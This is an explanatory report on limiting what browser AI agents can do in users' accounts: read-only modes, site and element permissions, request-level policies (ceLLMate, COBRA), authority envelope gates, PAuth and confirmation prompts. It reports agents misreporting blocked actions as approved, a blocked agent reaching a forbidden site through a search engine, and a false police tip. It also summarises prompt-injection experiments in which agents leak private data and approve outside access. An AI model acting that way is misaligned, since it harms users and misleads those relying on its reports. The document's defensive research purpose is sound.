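A server that accepts Rich Authorization Requests can publish the names of the request types it supports, but the standard gives it no way to publish the fields each type contains. Developers have to learn these from documentation or a private agreement, so an agent at an unfamiliar shop couldn't write a valid order request even if the shop accepts such requests. The draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) would let software look up the fields and learn from an error what a rejected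 request was missing.

Narrow credentials are more common where a mistake would do the most harm. Mail, file storage, payments and banking services often offer staff roles or APIs with scopes. A user who keeps the agent out of their ordinary session on these services avoids much of the danger, even if every shop still requires a full login.

The custodian in Yu and colleagues' protocol also partly solves this, because it works with credentials the service already accepts. If a service issues one all-powerful API key, the custodian can keep the key and allow the agent one approved operation at a time. The service would still carry out any request made with the key, so the protection depends entirely on the custodian.

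The protocol is easiest to apply to API calls, which usually correspond to operations a user can recognize. Clicks are harder to handle, since one click on a shop's page may send several requests that mean little to the customer. If the shop has neither an API nor a limited role, the only credential a customer can give the agent to check a delivery date is the full session. Software in the browser, or between the browser and the shop, then has to restrict the agent by letting it open pages but blocking its attempts to change anything.

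## Making the agent's access read-only

Read-only mode lets an agent view content but not change anything. If the agent uses a token with the scope `orders.read`, the shop's API enforces this limit. If it uses the customer's ordinary session, the shop accepts every kind of request, so other software has to identify and block changes. That software might prevent all clicking on a site, cover particular buttons, or stop certain requests before they leave the browser. Another option is to keep the agent signed out, so it has no account to change. All of these could be called read-only, but they leave the agent able to do quite different things.

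### Assistants that can't click

The simplest option is to give the agent no way to click or type. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests in January and February 2026, the assistants in Brave, Microsoft Edge and Firefox didn't enter text into a page even when the user asked. Firefox had the most restricted design. The user pressed a "Summarize page" button, the browser put the page's text into a prompt, and the assistant received nothing else about the page.

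It is harder to tell how firm the restriction is for the other assistants, because the tests couldn't always distinguish an assistant that lacks the tools to act from one whose model has learned to refuse. Missing tools are the firmer restriction, since a clever prompt injection might overcome a refusal but can't give the assistant new tools.

In all the tested browsers, the assistant could read pages as the signed-in user saw them, even if it didn't act. Edge's Copilot could also read the user's other open tabs, including those from other sites.

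### Read-only by site

Google has designed a version of read-only access for an agent that does click, which *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) calls Agent Origin Sets. An origin is the combination of scheme, host name and port in a web address, and usually corresponds to one website or part of one. For each task, Chrome would keep a set of read-only origins, from which the model may receive content, and a set of read-writable origins, where it may also click and type. If the user wants to buy the ingredients for a recipe, for example, the recipe site could be read-only and the grocery shop read-writable.

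A gating function decides which origins to admit:

1. The planner, which is the model that chooses the agent's actions, proposes going to a new origin.
2. A separate model checks whether that origin is relevant to the user's task. It doesn't receive the content of web pages, so text on a page can't instruct it directly.
3. If the origin passes, Chrome adds it to the set and opens the page. Chrome makes the same check when a page sends the tab to a new origin by itself.

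The design also withholds some content from the model. Many pages contain iframes, which display content from another site, such as an advertisement. If the iframe's origin isn't in the set, the user sees the advertisement but the model doesn't, so the model can't follow an instruction hidden in it.

Chrome also checks the URLs that the model writes, using a fixed rule that allows only known, public ones. Without this check, a model could leak a customer's home address by adding it to the end of a URL, because the receiving site gets the whole URL as soon as the browser opens it.

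Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that it is unclear how the gating function judges relevance, or how reliable its judgement is when the input is malicious. The function doesn't read web pages, but the planner does, and a prompt injection could lead it to propose a harmful site that sounds relevant.

A more basic limit is that write access covers the whole site. If the invented shop is read-writable, the agent can open an order, but it can also cancel it, and it can take all 12 actions unless another control intervenes, such as Chrome's confirmation before a purchase. If the shop is read-only, the agent can't click at all, even to open a menu or the next page of orders. It probably can't go straight to the order either, because the order's address isn't public. So even checking a delivery may require the shop to be read-writable.

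Google seems to have released only part of this design. Parker says the first version tracked only the read-writable set. Chrome's agent, auto browse, launched on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). Around that time, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Gemini in Chrome still read iframes from other origins when they asked it to summarize a page. That result isn't conclusive, since a gating function might reasonably classify an iframe as relevant to a summary of the page containing it.

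In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described limiting the agent to origins relevant to its task, but didn't mention a separate read-only set. The public source code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Chrome, suggests the same. A check on navigation between origins is on by default, while the option to mask other sites' iframes in screenshots belongs to a feature that is off by default. Google can override these defaults for some users, so the code doesn't prove which settings a particular user has. For now, it's reasonable to assume that Chrome limits which sites the agent can visit, but doesn't keep a set of sites that the agent can only read.

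### Read-only by page element

A finer control would let the agent use only some parts of a page. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a prototype that does this. Each permission combines a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. Resources form a hierarchy, so permission to read the calendar for all of 2026 includes June.

For each web page, a configuration file lists the protected elements and the permission each one requires. AC4A compares these requirements with the permissions the user has granted, and covers any element that the agent isn't allowed to use with a dark box. It repeats the comparison whenever the page or the permissions change. In effect, it calculates

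Remaining = Need − Granted

and gives access only if nothing remains. If the agent needs to read June and July but has permission only for June, July remains and AC4A refuses. It makes a separate calculation for each action, so permission to read never counts as permission to write.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrate this with a game of tic-tac-toe. The agent can play freely, but the history of earlier games is protected. The configuration file requires read permission for viewing the history and write permission for the delete buttons. With neither permission, the agent sees a dark box in place of the history. Once the user grants read permission, the history appears but the delete buttons stay covered until the user also grants write permission.

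Another test used a more realistic task, booking a flight with Outlook's calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. With read permission for June 2026, the agent could see that month's events, but it couldn't see July or add an event on 29 June. On Expedia, permission to read flights let the agent see the flight search, but a car-rental pop-up stayed covered. The agent couldn't book a flight until the user granted permission to create that particular booking, and the card details needed a further permission.

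The evaluation consists of these two case studies. Sharma and Grossman deliberately triggered requests that AC4A should block, and it blocked them. They don't report how often it fails, or how many ordinary tasks an agent can still finish with it. They also don't report trying to get around the boxes, for instance with the keyboard. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Claude's Chrome extension could run its own code in a page, and an agent that can do this might be able to remove a box.

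The configuration files are the main practical difficulty. A page element the file doesn't mention needs no permission, so if the shop added a "Cancel all orders" button, the agent could use it until someone updated the file. Sharma and Grossman wrote a working file for Outlook without Microsoft's help, but they warn that a site redesign can break such files. Some sites randomize the internal names of their page elements, so the file has to identify a button by something more stable, such as its label.

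The shop could take over this work by publishing its own rules. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a file called `agent-permissions.json`, in which a site can, for example, tell agents not to click any element marked `no-agent`. The shop's developers know what their buttons do, so they can keep the list correct more easily than outsiders can. But the file only restricts agents that comply with it, and the site has to detect and block the others. The shop also writes the rules for agents in general, so they may permit much more than a customer wants from an agent checking a delivery date.

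### Read-only by request

A proxy between the agent and the site could filter the agent's requests by HTTP method, regardless of how the page looks. Browsers normally use GET to fetch a page and POST to submit a form. The HTTP standard defines GET as a safe method, meaning that the sender isn't asking for any change. The proxy could therefore allow GET and block POST, along with the rarer methods PUT, PATCH and DELETE. It would have to start filtering after sign-in, because login forms normally use POST too.

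This needs no configuration file for each page, and it works however the agent presses the button. Unfortunately, websites don't follow the convention consistently:

| Request to the shop | Method | Does it change anything? | Result if only GET is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an order | GET | No | Allowed, correctly |
| Place an order | POST | Yes | Blocked, correctly |
| Search old orders with a long form | POST | No | Blocked unnecessarily |
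| Follow a "Cancel order" link | GET | Yes | Allowed, and the order is cancelled |

Searches often use POST because their filters are too long or too private to put in a web address. Many modern sites also use GraphQL, a query language that commonly sends both reads and changes by POST to a single address. On such a site, the proxy might block the order list itself.

Changes made by GET are more dangerous because the proxy lets them through. In 2005 Google released Web Accelerator, a program that fetched the links on a page in advance so that they would open faster. Some web applications used ordinary links to delete things, so the program deleted users' content when it fetched those links. Careful developers avoid such links, but unsubscribe links in emails still sometimes take effect as soon as someone opens them. Even opening a message usually marks it as read.

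A GET request can also send private information out in the web address, and blocking POST doesn't prevent this. Chrome's design therefore restricts the addresses a model may write. A better filter would recognize what each request does on a particular site. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) checks every request against a policy that makes these distinctions.

### Browsing without signing in

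An agent that isn't signed in can't read or change the user's account. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) explains that whether an agent is signed in depends partly on where its browser runs. An agent installed as a browser extension inherits the user's signed-in sessions. An agent that opens a clean browser on the user's computer, or works on a remote machine, starts without them, although the user may be able to sign in there.

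In the logged-out mode of OpenAI's Atlas browser, the agent used no existing cookies and wasn't signed in to any account without the user's specific approval, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. OpenAI has since retired Atlas (*ChatGPT Atlas retirement*) and directs users to its desktop app or a Chrome extension (*Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*).

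The desktop app has a built-in browser with its own cookies, separate from the user's Chrome profile, so the agent starts logged out. An earlier version of the documentation, OpenAI's *In-app browser*, ruled out signed-in pages, so the agent always stayed logged out. The current article, OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, says that users can sign in, and can clear the cookies and logged-in status afterwards.

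OpenAI's Codex Chrome extension works in the user's signed-in Chrome. OpenAI advises trying the in-app browser first for public pages.

Brave's agent, which can act on pages, runs in a separate profile, so it starts without the user's logins. The feature is still an opt-in test, but it has been available in all of Brave's release channels since May 2026.

A logged-out agent may be enough for the delivery check, because many carriers show the expected date on a public page if the customer has a tracking number. But a logged-out agent can still submit public forms. The harm from Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the Philadelphia police, for example, didn't depend on access to anyone's account.

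### Read-only access to the shop account

If read-only access works perfectly, the agent keeps 5 of the shop's 12 actions. The delivery check needs only 2 of them, so the agent can still view the saved addresses, the saved cards and the messages without needing to.

The methods come close to this result in different ways:

| Restriction | Shop actions left | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Shop set as a read-only site | At most 5 | Without clicking, the agent may not reach the order |
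| Shop set as a writable site | 12 | Every action is still available |
| Buttons covered, all reading permitted | 5 | Someone has to map the shop's pages |
| Buttons covered, only the order list and one order permitted | 2 | The map has to be more detailed |
| Only GET requests allowed | About 5 | The number depends on how the shop was built |
| No sign-in | 0 | The agent can't open the order in the account |

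Only the detailed version of element control removes the three excess reads, because it limits what the agent can see as well as what it can do. The other methods give the agent access to either too much of the account or too little.

### What reading can still expose

Private information can leave the shop's website as soon as the agent reads it. The security firm Trail of Bits notes in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) that page content often goes to another company's servers, where the model runs. The customer has no control over it there. The agent may also repeat private details in an answer that the customer then shares, for example by forwarding a summary of a late delivery to a neighbour.

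The agent can also copy what it has read into another site. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with imitation websites. An agent first completed a task on a page containing private information, such as a bank or pharmacy account. It then went to a different site, where an attacker had planted an instruction to reveal what it had read. All five browser agents in the main test leaked information this way.

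The rates varied widely by site. With GPT-5.4 as its model, the open-source browser BrowserOS copied the private data into imitation Reddit pages in 3% to 42% of runs, depending on the kind of account, and into imitation Google Forms pages in 81% to 100%. One likely reason is that requests for personal details are normal in a form.

Read-only access to the bank or pharmacy wouldn't have prevented these leaks, because the agent only read there and did its writing elsewhere. Chrome's two sets of origins would give an agent fewer places to write, but they allow data to pass from a read-only site to a writable one, because otherwise the agent couldn't put the recipe's ingredients in the shopping basket.

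Without the planted instruction, Wang and colleagues saw no leaks when the agent visited the two sites one after the other. But BrowserOS copied private data in every run when they placed the private page in an iframe on the second site and asked for tasks such as summarizing the whole page and entering the summary in a text box. Chrome's plan to withhold unrelated iframes is meant to prevent this kind of leak.

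Wang and colleagues' remedy, SOPGuard, labels everything the agent reads with its origin and carries the labels over to whatever the agent writes from it. If the agent tries to enter labelled data on another site, the browser stops and asks the user. This reduced the leakage rate to zero in their tests and slowed the browser by about 2% to 6%. The user still has to answer correctly, though, and the browser would presumably also ask about the recipe.

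People also often want an agent to change something, which read-only access doesn't allow. Google's testers used auto browse to schedule appointments and fill in tedious forms, according to Bloomberg. In one of Berschadski's examples, an agent reads public profiles on networking sites and creates files for promising candidates in a recruiter's own system. Read-only access would be enough for the networking sites, but the agent would need write access to the recruiter's system.

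The shop customer has the same problem when a parcel is late and they want to cancel the order. Read-only access lets the agent find the order but not cancel it. Going back to the full login would let the agent cancel it, but would also let it make the six other changes the customer didn't ask for.

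## Allowing only the changes the task needs

Suppose the customer of the invented shop asks the agent to reorder one pack of coffee filters for under $30. The agent has to open the order list, find the old order and place a new one. These are 3 of the shop's 12 actions, and only placing the order changes anything. But a general permission to place orders would also let the agent buy a $900 television. The permission therefore has to specify the product, cap the price and expire after one purchase.

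### Why a rule about clicks doesn't work

The agent shops by clicking, but *ceLLMate* points out that a rule allowing clicks only at certain coordinates would make no sense, because what appears there changes with the page and the screen resolution.

Rules about other commands are also easy to get around, even by accident. ceLLMate reports a preliminary experiment in which a browser agent, blocked from going directly to the site Hacker News, searched for it on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. AC4A covers individual buttons, which avoids coordinates, but it still needs an up-to-date list of the buttons on every page.

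ceLLMate checks the requests the browser sends to a site instead of the agent's clicks. However the agent presses the order button, the browser has to send the shop a request before anything happens to the account. These requests also have much more stable meanings than clicks. On GitLab, a site where programmers store and share code, a POST request to an address ending in `user_settings/ssh_keys` adds a key that can give its holder access to the user's code.

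### How ceLLMate would handle the reorder

ceLLMate is a browser extension that works with any browser agent. Its check has five steps:

1. The site publishes an agent sitemap, which lists the requests that matter for security and gives each one a meaningful name, such as `PlaceOrder`. An entry identifies a request by its method, its address and, if necessary, its contents.
2. The site's developers, or someone else the user trusts, write a library of policies. Each policy allows an action, denies it, or allows it under a condition, such as a maximum price.
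3. A language model reads the user's task and predicts which sites the agent will need. For each site, it picks the smallest sufficient set of policies and fills in any limits. It doesn't read web pages at this stage, so a prompt injection on a page can't influence the choice.
4. The user sees the chosen policies and limits, and can change them before approving.
5. The extension compares every request from the agent's browser session with the approved policies, which stay fixed until the user changes them.

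The invented shop's sitemap and the policy for the reorder might look like this:

| Request | Name in the sitemap | Rule for this task |
|---|---|---|
| `GET /orders` | `ViewOrders` | Allow |
| `GET /orders/{number}` | `ViewOrder` | Allow |
| `POST /basket` | `AddToBasket` | Allow for one pack of the coffee filters |
| `POST /checkout/place-order` | `PlaceOrder` | Allow once, if the total is under $30 and the parcel goes to the customer's usual address |
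| `POST /orders/{number}/cancel` | `CancelOrder` | Deny |
| Requests for the other eight actions | Various | Deny |

The earlier list of 12 actions included filling the basket as part of placing an order, but it needs its own entry in the sitemap because the browser sends a separate request for it. Naming each request also solves the main problem with filtering by HTTP method. If the shop cancels orders through a GET link, the sitemap can label that link `CancelOrder`, and the extension will block it.

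Without the word "once", the agent could place five orders of $29, each within the price limit. ceLLMate can count matching requests and refuse any beyond a maximum the user sets.

The price limit is harder to enforce when the request that places an order doesn't include the total. Amazon's doesn't, so the Amazon sitemap in *ceLLMate* identifies where the checkout page displays the total, and the extension reads it from there. If the agent changed the quantity and ordered immediately, the extension might check the old total. To prevent this, *ceLLMate* adds a small program that slows the agent down until the page has updated.

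This policy still lets the agent buy things the task doesn't call for. Suppose the basket already contains a $10 mug that the customer left there last week. If the filters cost $15, the total is $25, and the agent can buy both without breaking any rule. To prevent this, the `PlaceOrder` entry would have to include the contents of the basket as well as the total.

### Tests of ceLLMate

ceLLMate's developers tested its blocking on GitLab tasks from WASP, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on web agents. The user's task was to comment on an issue, which is a report of a problem in a software project, or to upvote it. The attacker's 12 goals included deleting a project and stealing access tokens.

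The benchmark's own injections rarely succeed from start to finish, so they would have been a weak test. The developers instead wrote 12 scripts to carry out the attacker's goals directly, as though an injection had taken complete control of the agent, and ceLLMate blocked all of them.

That result shows that the extension enforces a correct policy even against a fully compromised agent, but not how often the policy will be correct. Also, none of the 12 goals could be reached through an action the policy allowed. An attacker who only wanted the agent to post an offensive comment, for example, would have succeeded because the task included commenting.

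ceLLMate added a modest delay. A series of 11 page visits on GitLab took 13.93 seconds without it, 7.25% longer with a sitemap of 100 entries, and 15% longer with 300. An agent usually spends much more time than this waiting for its model.

The developers tested policy selection separately, on 209 shopping, travel and software tasks. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all chose exactly the right policies in more than 94% of tasks in each category. But for the reorder, the model must also fill in limits correctly, which only 32 of the shopping tasks tested. Claude Opus 4.5 got 31 of them completely right, GPT-5.1 got 27 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 26, or 81%. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

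Some of the mistakes would only inconvenience the user. When a task was to create a list and then rename it, one model chose only the policy for creating lists, so the agent couldn't have finished. Other mistakes allowed the agent to do more than the task needed. When a task asked for a sofa under $300 on a wishlist, one model chose a policy for adding items to the shopping cart, apparently because that policy had a price limit. The user can catch such errors at the confirmation step if they read the policies carefully.

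### Site cooperation and a correct policy

ceLLMate needs a good sitemap for every site where it is to restrict individual actions. If a sitemap leaves out a request or mislabels it, the user is no better protected from that request than before.

In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) measured how much the sitemaps matter. Their system, COBRA, uses a modified version of ceLLMate's proxy. Without a sitemap, it can only restrict which sites the agent contacts. Of 19 WASP attacks that needed a forbidden request, this restriction stopped the 5 that went to another site, but the 14 on the same site succeeded. With sitemaps, COBRA blocked all 19, and the agent could still do its legitimate tasks.

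Websites rarely publish such sitemaps. Zingrillo and colleagues built a crawler that explores a site and drafts its sitemap. The drafts included every operation needed for 18 of 25 general web tasks and 18 of 26 Reddit tasks. Someone still has to review the drafts and update them when the site changes. If a draft omits a field such as the delivery address, no policy can restrict that field.

Some sites have more reason to help than others. Developers already maintain similar files, such as `robots.txt`, and a shop benefits if customers can safely send agents to buy things. But a site that depends on advertising may prefer human visitors. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* expects the same split for its own proposal, with shops, booking services and documentation sites most likely to adopt it. That manifest relies on agents to comply, whereas ceLLMate enforces its rules on any agent that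 uses the protected browser session.

The policy must also be correct. Surapani and colleagues warn that letting a model write its own permissions is circular, since someone who manipulates the prompt could obtain more authority for the agent. ceLLMate reduces this risk by having the model choose from policies people have already written and asking the user to approve the choice. It can do little about a vague request, so it refuses access if the task doesn't identify the site.

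A policy can also be right for the task as a whole but too broad at a particular moment. Suppose the customer says, "If the last filters arrived damaged, return them. Otherwise, reorder." The agent needs permission for both actions, and ceLLMate would allow both throughout. COBRA writes a plan with separate branches before the agent opens any page and gives each branch its own permissions, so an agent that is reordering can't start a return. COBRA can't determine on its own whether the filters were damaged, so it is designed to ask the user in advance if only untrusted text could answer that.

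COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in the benchmark that Zingrillo and colleagues designed. When they switched off the protection that each attack targeted, 174 succeeded. However, the agent completes fewer tasks when it has to follow a plan, because it is hard to plan for pages that the planner hasn't seen. On 361 ordinary computer tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as a normal agent and 38.8% inside COBRA.

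### The authority envelope gate

The shop can also check the agent's requests. This is especially useful for actions that give someone else access to an account, such as connecting an outside app, because an agent using the account holder's session can itself approve the consent screen.

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested how easily text on a web page could steer an agent into doing this. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page. Text on the page presented an access request as a step in the work, and the agent followed a link and approved it. In the other, the user asked the agent to finish some setup work. The page supplied the address for a webhook, which automatically sends an account's events to an outside address. The user hadn't chosen that address.

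Hossen's defence, the authority envelope gate, uses an "envelope" that lists the grants the user's task authorizes. For an access request, the envelope specifies the app, the account and the permissions. For a webhook, it specifies the exact address. The service receives the envelope before the agent starts, so nothing the agent reads later can add to it. The service completes a request to grant access only if it matches a grant in the envelope. A summary task authorizes no grants, so its envelope is empty. The envelope for the coffee filter order is also empty, so a shop with this gate would refuse any attempt to connect an app during that task.

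Hossen ran the tests in June 2026 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5:

| Defence | Unauthorized actions completed | Authorized actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73 of 73 | 10 of 10 in the main comparison |
| Written instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 only | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Authority envelope gate | 0 of 70 | 73 of 73 |

The agents made no unauthorized request in any of the 92 runs where harmless text replaced the attack, so the attack text caused the approvals.

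Another test checked whether the details in the envelope mattered. The user authorized an app to access one account, but the page requested access to a different account for the same app. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the wrong request in all five runs, and the gate rejected it each time. GPT-5.5 noticed the mismatch in all eight of its runs and didn't submit anything. An envelope that named only the app would have allowed Claude's wrong requests.

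The perfect scores come from a small and favourable testbed. Hossen ran the service on a local machine, with no login and no password request before the approval. The main experiment used one attack text per scenario, and each combination of conditions had at most 10 runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and stronger models than GPT-5.5 were available by late 2026. In Hossen's tests, the attack's success varied with the model and the wording, so 73 out of 73 is not an estimate of how often current agents would fail.

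The gate's own result should depend much less on the model, since the service applies the same comparison to every request. But the gate relies on the service recognizing that an agent is present and receiving the correct limits through a channel that web pages can't alter. Hossen's testbed met both conditions. A simple program worked out some of the envelopes by matching two fixed forms of request, and treated every other task as authorizing nothing. Real users phrase tasks in many ways, and a program that interprets them will sometimes make mistakes.

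The gate also doesn't stop the agent from misleading the user. In 49 of the 53 blocked attacks involving an access request, the agent's final report listed approving the request as a next step. In two others, it reported that access had been approved when it hadn't. A user who trusted the report might approve the request themselves, so the service should tell the user directly what it blocked.

### Written instructions and enforced limits

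The instruction in Hossen's experiment was nearly the same as the gate's policy. Under it, the model was not to trust text on web pages, and only the user's task could authorize a grant. Claude Haiku 4.5 still completed 7 of the 10 attacks with the instruction, compared with all 10 without it.

The same instruction looked much more effective on another version of the pages, where only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded. Those pages used terms such as "OAuth consent", and their addresses and code labelled the parties' roles. The model may have relied on these clues, although the two versions differed in several ways at once. An attacker wouldn't normally include these labels, so a developer who tested only on the labelled pages would have overestimated how well the instruction works.

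An enforced limit doesn't depend on the model behaving well. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, isolated the limit's effect with a method called paired replay. An agent reads content containing an injection and chooses an action. The experimenter then sends the identical request to a simulated service under different credentials. Any difference in the outcome must come from the credentials, because the model's decision is the same.

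The main experiment tested five small models, running locally, on 128 invented scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. With a broad credential, the service carried out a harmful action after 8.9% to 37.8% of the decisions, depending on the model. With credentials limited to the task's actions and objects, it never did. The models had chosen actions outside the task 2,054 times, and the narrower credentials stopped the service from carrying out those actions without changing the models' choices.

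Hagverdiyev wrote the limits for each task by hand, so the result of zero shows what correct limits can do, but not how to produce them. The models are also much weaker than those in leading agents. A stronger model might choose fewer harmful actions, so the limits would matter less often, but they would still help whenever it made a mistake.

Instructions remain useful where software can't write a precise rule. Goel and Gurevych found that a few extra sentences of instructions can greatly reduce the private information that agents put in messages. A check on requests can restrict who receives a message, but it can't easily determine whether the message should mention the vet.

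### Limits that depend on the task

For the coffee filters, the customer can state every limit in advance, but some tasks, such as paying a quarter of a credit card balance, depend on values that nobody knows yet. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that no fixed permission can express this, because the right amount depends on what another service reports while the task is running. Their system, PAuth, gives each service the user's signed task, and the service works out from it which calls to expect.

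In one example, the user asks the agent to buy the cheapest item in a shop if it costs less than $80, then pay by bank transfer. The bank uses a language model to translate the task into a short program, and ordinary software derives the payment rules from that program. The shop signs the information it gives the agent, including the price and the basket total. The agent can't forge the shop's signature, so it can't invent a total. The bank checks the signatures, confirms that the price was below $80, and accepts only a transfer of the exact total to the right account.

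Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks, for example by changing an amount or a recipient. PAuth stopped all 634 calls and asked the user about them. With their original wording, 71 of the tasks ran without interruption, and the other 29 needed the user's approval because they left out details or referred to other files. After the researchers rewrote the unclear tasks, all 100 ran without interruption.

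PAuth works with structured calls to a service, so it wouldn't help an agent that clicks through an ordinary online shop. It also requires each service to read the user's task, which may make the user uncomfortable if the task explains why they need the money.

### Holding a change as a draft

Sometimes the customer can't describe the right purchase in advance. If the usual filters are out of stock, they may want to see the agent's choice before paying for it. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a server gateway that, by default, saves an agent's requested changes as drafts and leaves the account as it was. A person then approves or rejects each draft through a separate system that the agent's credentials can't open.

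OpenPort includes several protections for the time between the request and the change. The gateway can calculate what the change would do and create a fingerprint of the action, its details and its expected effect. If a later request to execute the change doesn't match the fingerprint, the gateway rejects it. An optional check records the current state of what the agent would change. Suppose the customer approves a $24 order, but the price rises to $31 before the shop processes it. If the recorded state includes the price, the gateway will reject the order and the customer must review it again.

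Agents sometimes repeat a request because the connection failed before they received a result, even though the first attempt may have worked. OpenPort lets the agent attach a unique key to each intended change. If the gateway receives a request with a key it has already used, it returns the earlier result instead of making the change again.

An administrator can let some actions run without review, but only for a set period. Risky actions must also meet conditions such as having a stated reason. Skipping review may be worthwhile for routine purchases, such as coffee filters, since reviewing each one would defeat much of the purpose of using an agent.

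An online shop's basket is already close to a draft. With a suitable sitemap, ceLLMate could let the agent fill the basket but deny `PlaceOrder`, leaving the customer to check the contents and place the order in their own session. The basket lacks some of OpenPort's protections, but the shop wouldn't have to build a new approval system.

### Browser, proxy or service

An enforcement point can only check what it can read, and it can only stop actions that pass through it. The three main choices differ on both counts:

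| Where the check runs | What it can read | Who has to set it up | How an unwanted change could get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Web requests and the contents of pages | The user or the browser's maker | Another extension interferes, or the agent works outside the browser |
| Proxy | Requests that pass through it and that it can decrypt | The user or their employer | The traffic takes another route, or the request omits the value that matters |
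| Service | Requests and its own records | The service | The service can't tell that an agent is acting, or another way of doing the same thing has no check |

The browser is the most practical place for an individual user to start, because an extension can protect them without changing the shop's servers. The extension can also read a price from the page when the request doesn't contain it. But the agent must not be able to change the browser's settings or use its developer tools, and ceLLMate doesn't yet interpret WebSocket connections, which some sites use for live updates. Building the check into the browser itself would be more secure, but the browser's maker would have to do it.

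A proxy can cover several browsers and programs at once, which suits a company. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the company has to configure its devices to let the proxy decrypt it. A proxy could apply Hossen's check to webhooks, because the request contains the whole address, but not to an access request whose details exist only in the service's records. Sharma and colleagues also suggest a trusted proxy for services that don't adopt PAuth. It would forward only authorized calls, but because it would hold the access token, an attacker who took it over could use everything the token allows.

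The service has the most reliable information. A shop, for example, calculates the total itself, so it doesn't have to read the price from a page, and it can check the agent's requests whichever browser or program sends them. For actions that are hard to reverse, such as granting access or transferring money, the service is the strongest place to put a check. But users have the least control over this check, since they can't make a service add it.

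For now, the shop that sells the coffee filters probably neither publishes a sitemap nor accepts limits on what an agent can do. The customer could use a sitemap that someone else maintains, if a reliable one exists. Otherwise, they have to rely on the agent's own software to stop and ask them before placing the order.

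## Choosing which actions the user must confirm

If the agent's software stops at the checkout, the customer sees what the agent is about to buy and allows or refuses it. This pause is called an action confirmation. It doesn't change what the login permits. The session could still place the order, but the software waits for the customer's approval before clicking.

Confirmations don't require the shop's cooperation, which may explain why they are so common. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent was working, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 accepted written policies. None relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe.

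### When the agent asks, and about what

The most predictable trigger for a confirmation is a fixed list. Parker explains that before Chrome's agent opens a site, the browser checks it against a list of sensitive sites, such as banking and medical ones, and asks the user to confirm if it finds a match. Ordinary software does this check, so a prompt injection can't make it skip the question. But software can't easily recognize the order button on an unfamiliar shopping site, so a model often has to judge whether the next click is risky, and it will sometimes be wrong.

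Asking before every action avoids having to choose which ones need confirmation, but it produces a great many questions. According to Wang and colleagues, a single request to rework some login code can make a coding agent ask dozens of times.

OpenAI advises developers to use three levels of approval. The user should take over for the final step of changing a password. The agent should ask immediately before it buys something, deletes data, sends a message or creates lasting access to an account. It can log in to a site or upload a file without asking again if the user's original request clearly allowed this.

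OpenAI also recommends delaying each question until the risky step, when the details are known. Sensitive data requires an earlier question, because a web page can transmit text while someone is still typing it. The agent therefore has to ask before it types a home address, not wait until it is about to press "Save".

The user may be approving one step, a plan, a website or a whole app. A step is the narrowest of these, but it can still include many actions. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model operate a computer by writing scripts, and one script can make many clicks. An OpenAI sample program shows the user each script and asks them to type "yes" before running it, which helps only people who can read code. OpenAI also tells developers to put checks inside the functions that the script uses.

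Approvals also differ in how long they last. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* gave administrators two durations for an ordinary website approval, either one turn (the agent's work on one message from the user) or the whole conversation. A saved "Always allow" is separate and lasts longer than both.

Finally, the software needs a rule for when the user doesn't answer. In OpenAI's sample program, any reply except "yes", including a blank line, counts as a refusal. Google's agent can work in a remote browser while the user's computer is off, and if a site asks for a login, the task stops until the user takes over. Either rule is safe, whereas software that went ahead after a time limit could place an order the user never approved.

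### Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT

Claude in Chrome has three permission modes, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* as it stood in August 2026. In "Manually approve", Claude asks before it acts. In "Automatically approve", Claude reviews each action for safety, blocks any it judges unsafe, and asks the user when necessary. In "Skip all approvals", Claude doesn't pause to ask, and nothing checks its actions automatically.

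The automatic mode is the default in the Cowork side panel, which most paid plans had by November. A new user who changes nothing is therefore asked to confirm an action only when Claude's checks require it. This is close to the arrangement that Wang and colleagues found in none of the 21 products they studied.

The manual mode works in two ways, depending on the panel. In the older side panel, Claude proposes a plan that lists its approach and the websites it will use, and works independently within that plan after the user clicks "Approve plan". The Cowork panel has no plan, and the user can allow each action once, allow everything on that website, or deny the request.

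If the user chooses "Always allow actions on this site", Claude still asks before three protected actions: downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information and granting authorizations. Anthropic also prohibits some actions, including purchases, account creation and permanent deletions, whatever the user has allowed.

Anthropic's documents don't fully agree about these limits. The permissions guide has Claude ask before entering sensitive data, but *Use Claude in Chrome safely* prohibits entering it. The guide also requires explicit permission for some actions in every mode, although Claude supposedly never asks in "Skip all approvals" mode. Neither document explains whether software enforces the prohibitions or Claude has only learned to follow them.

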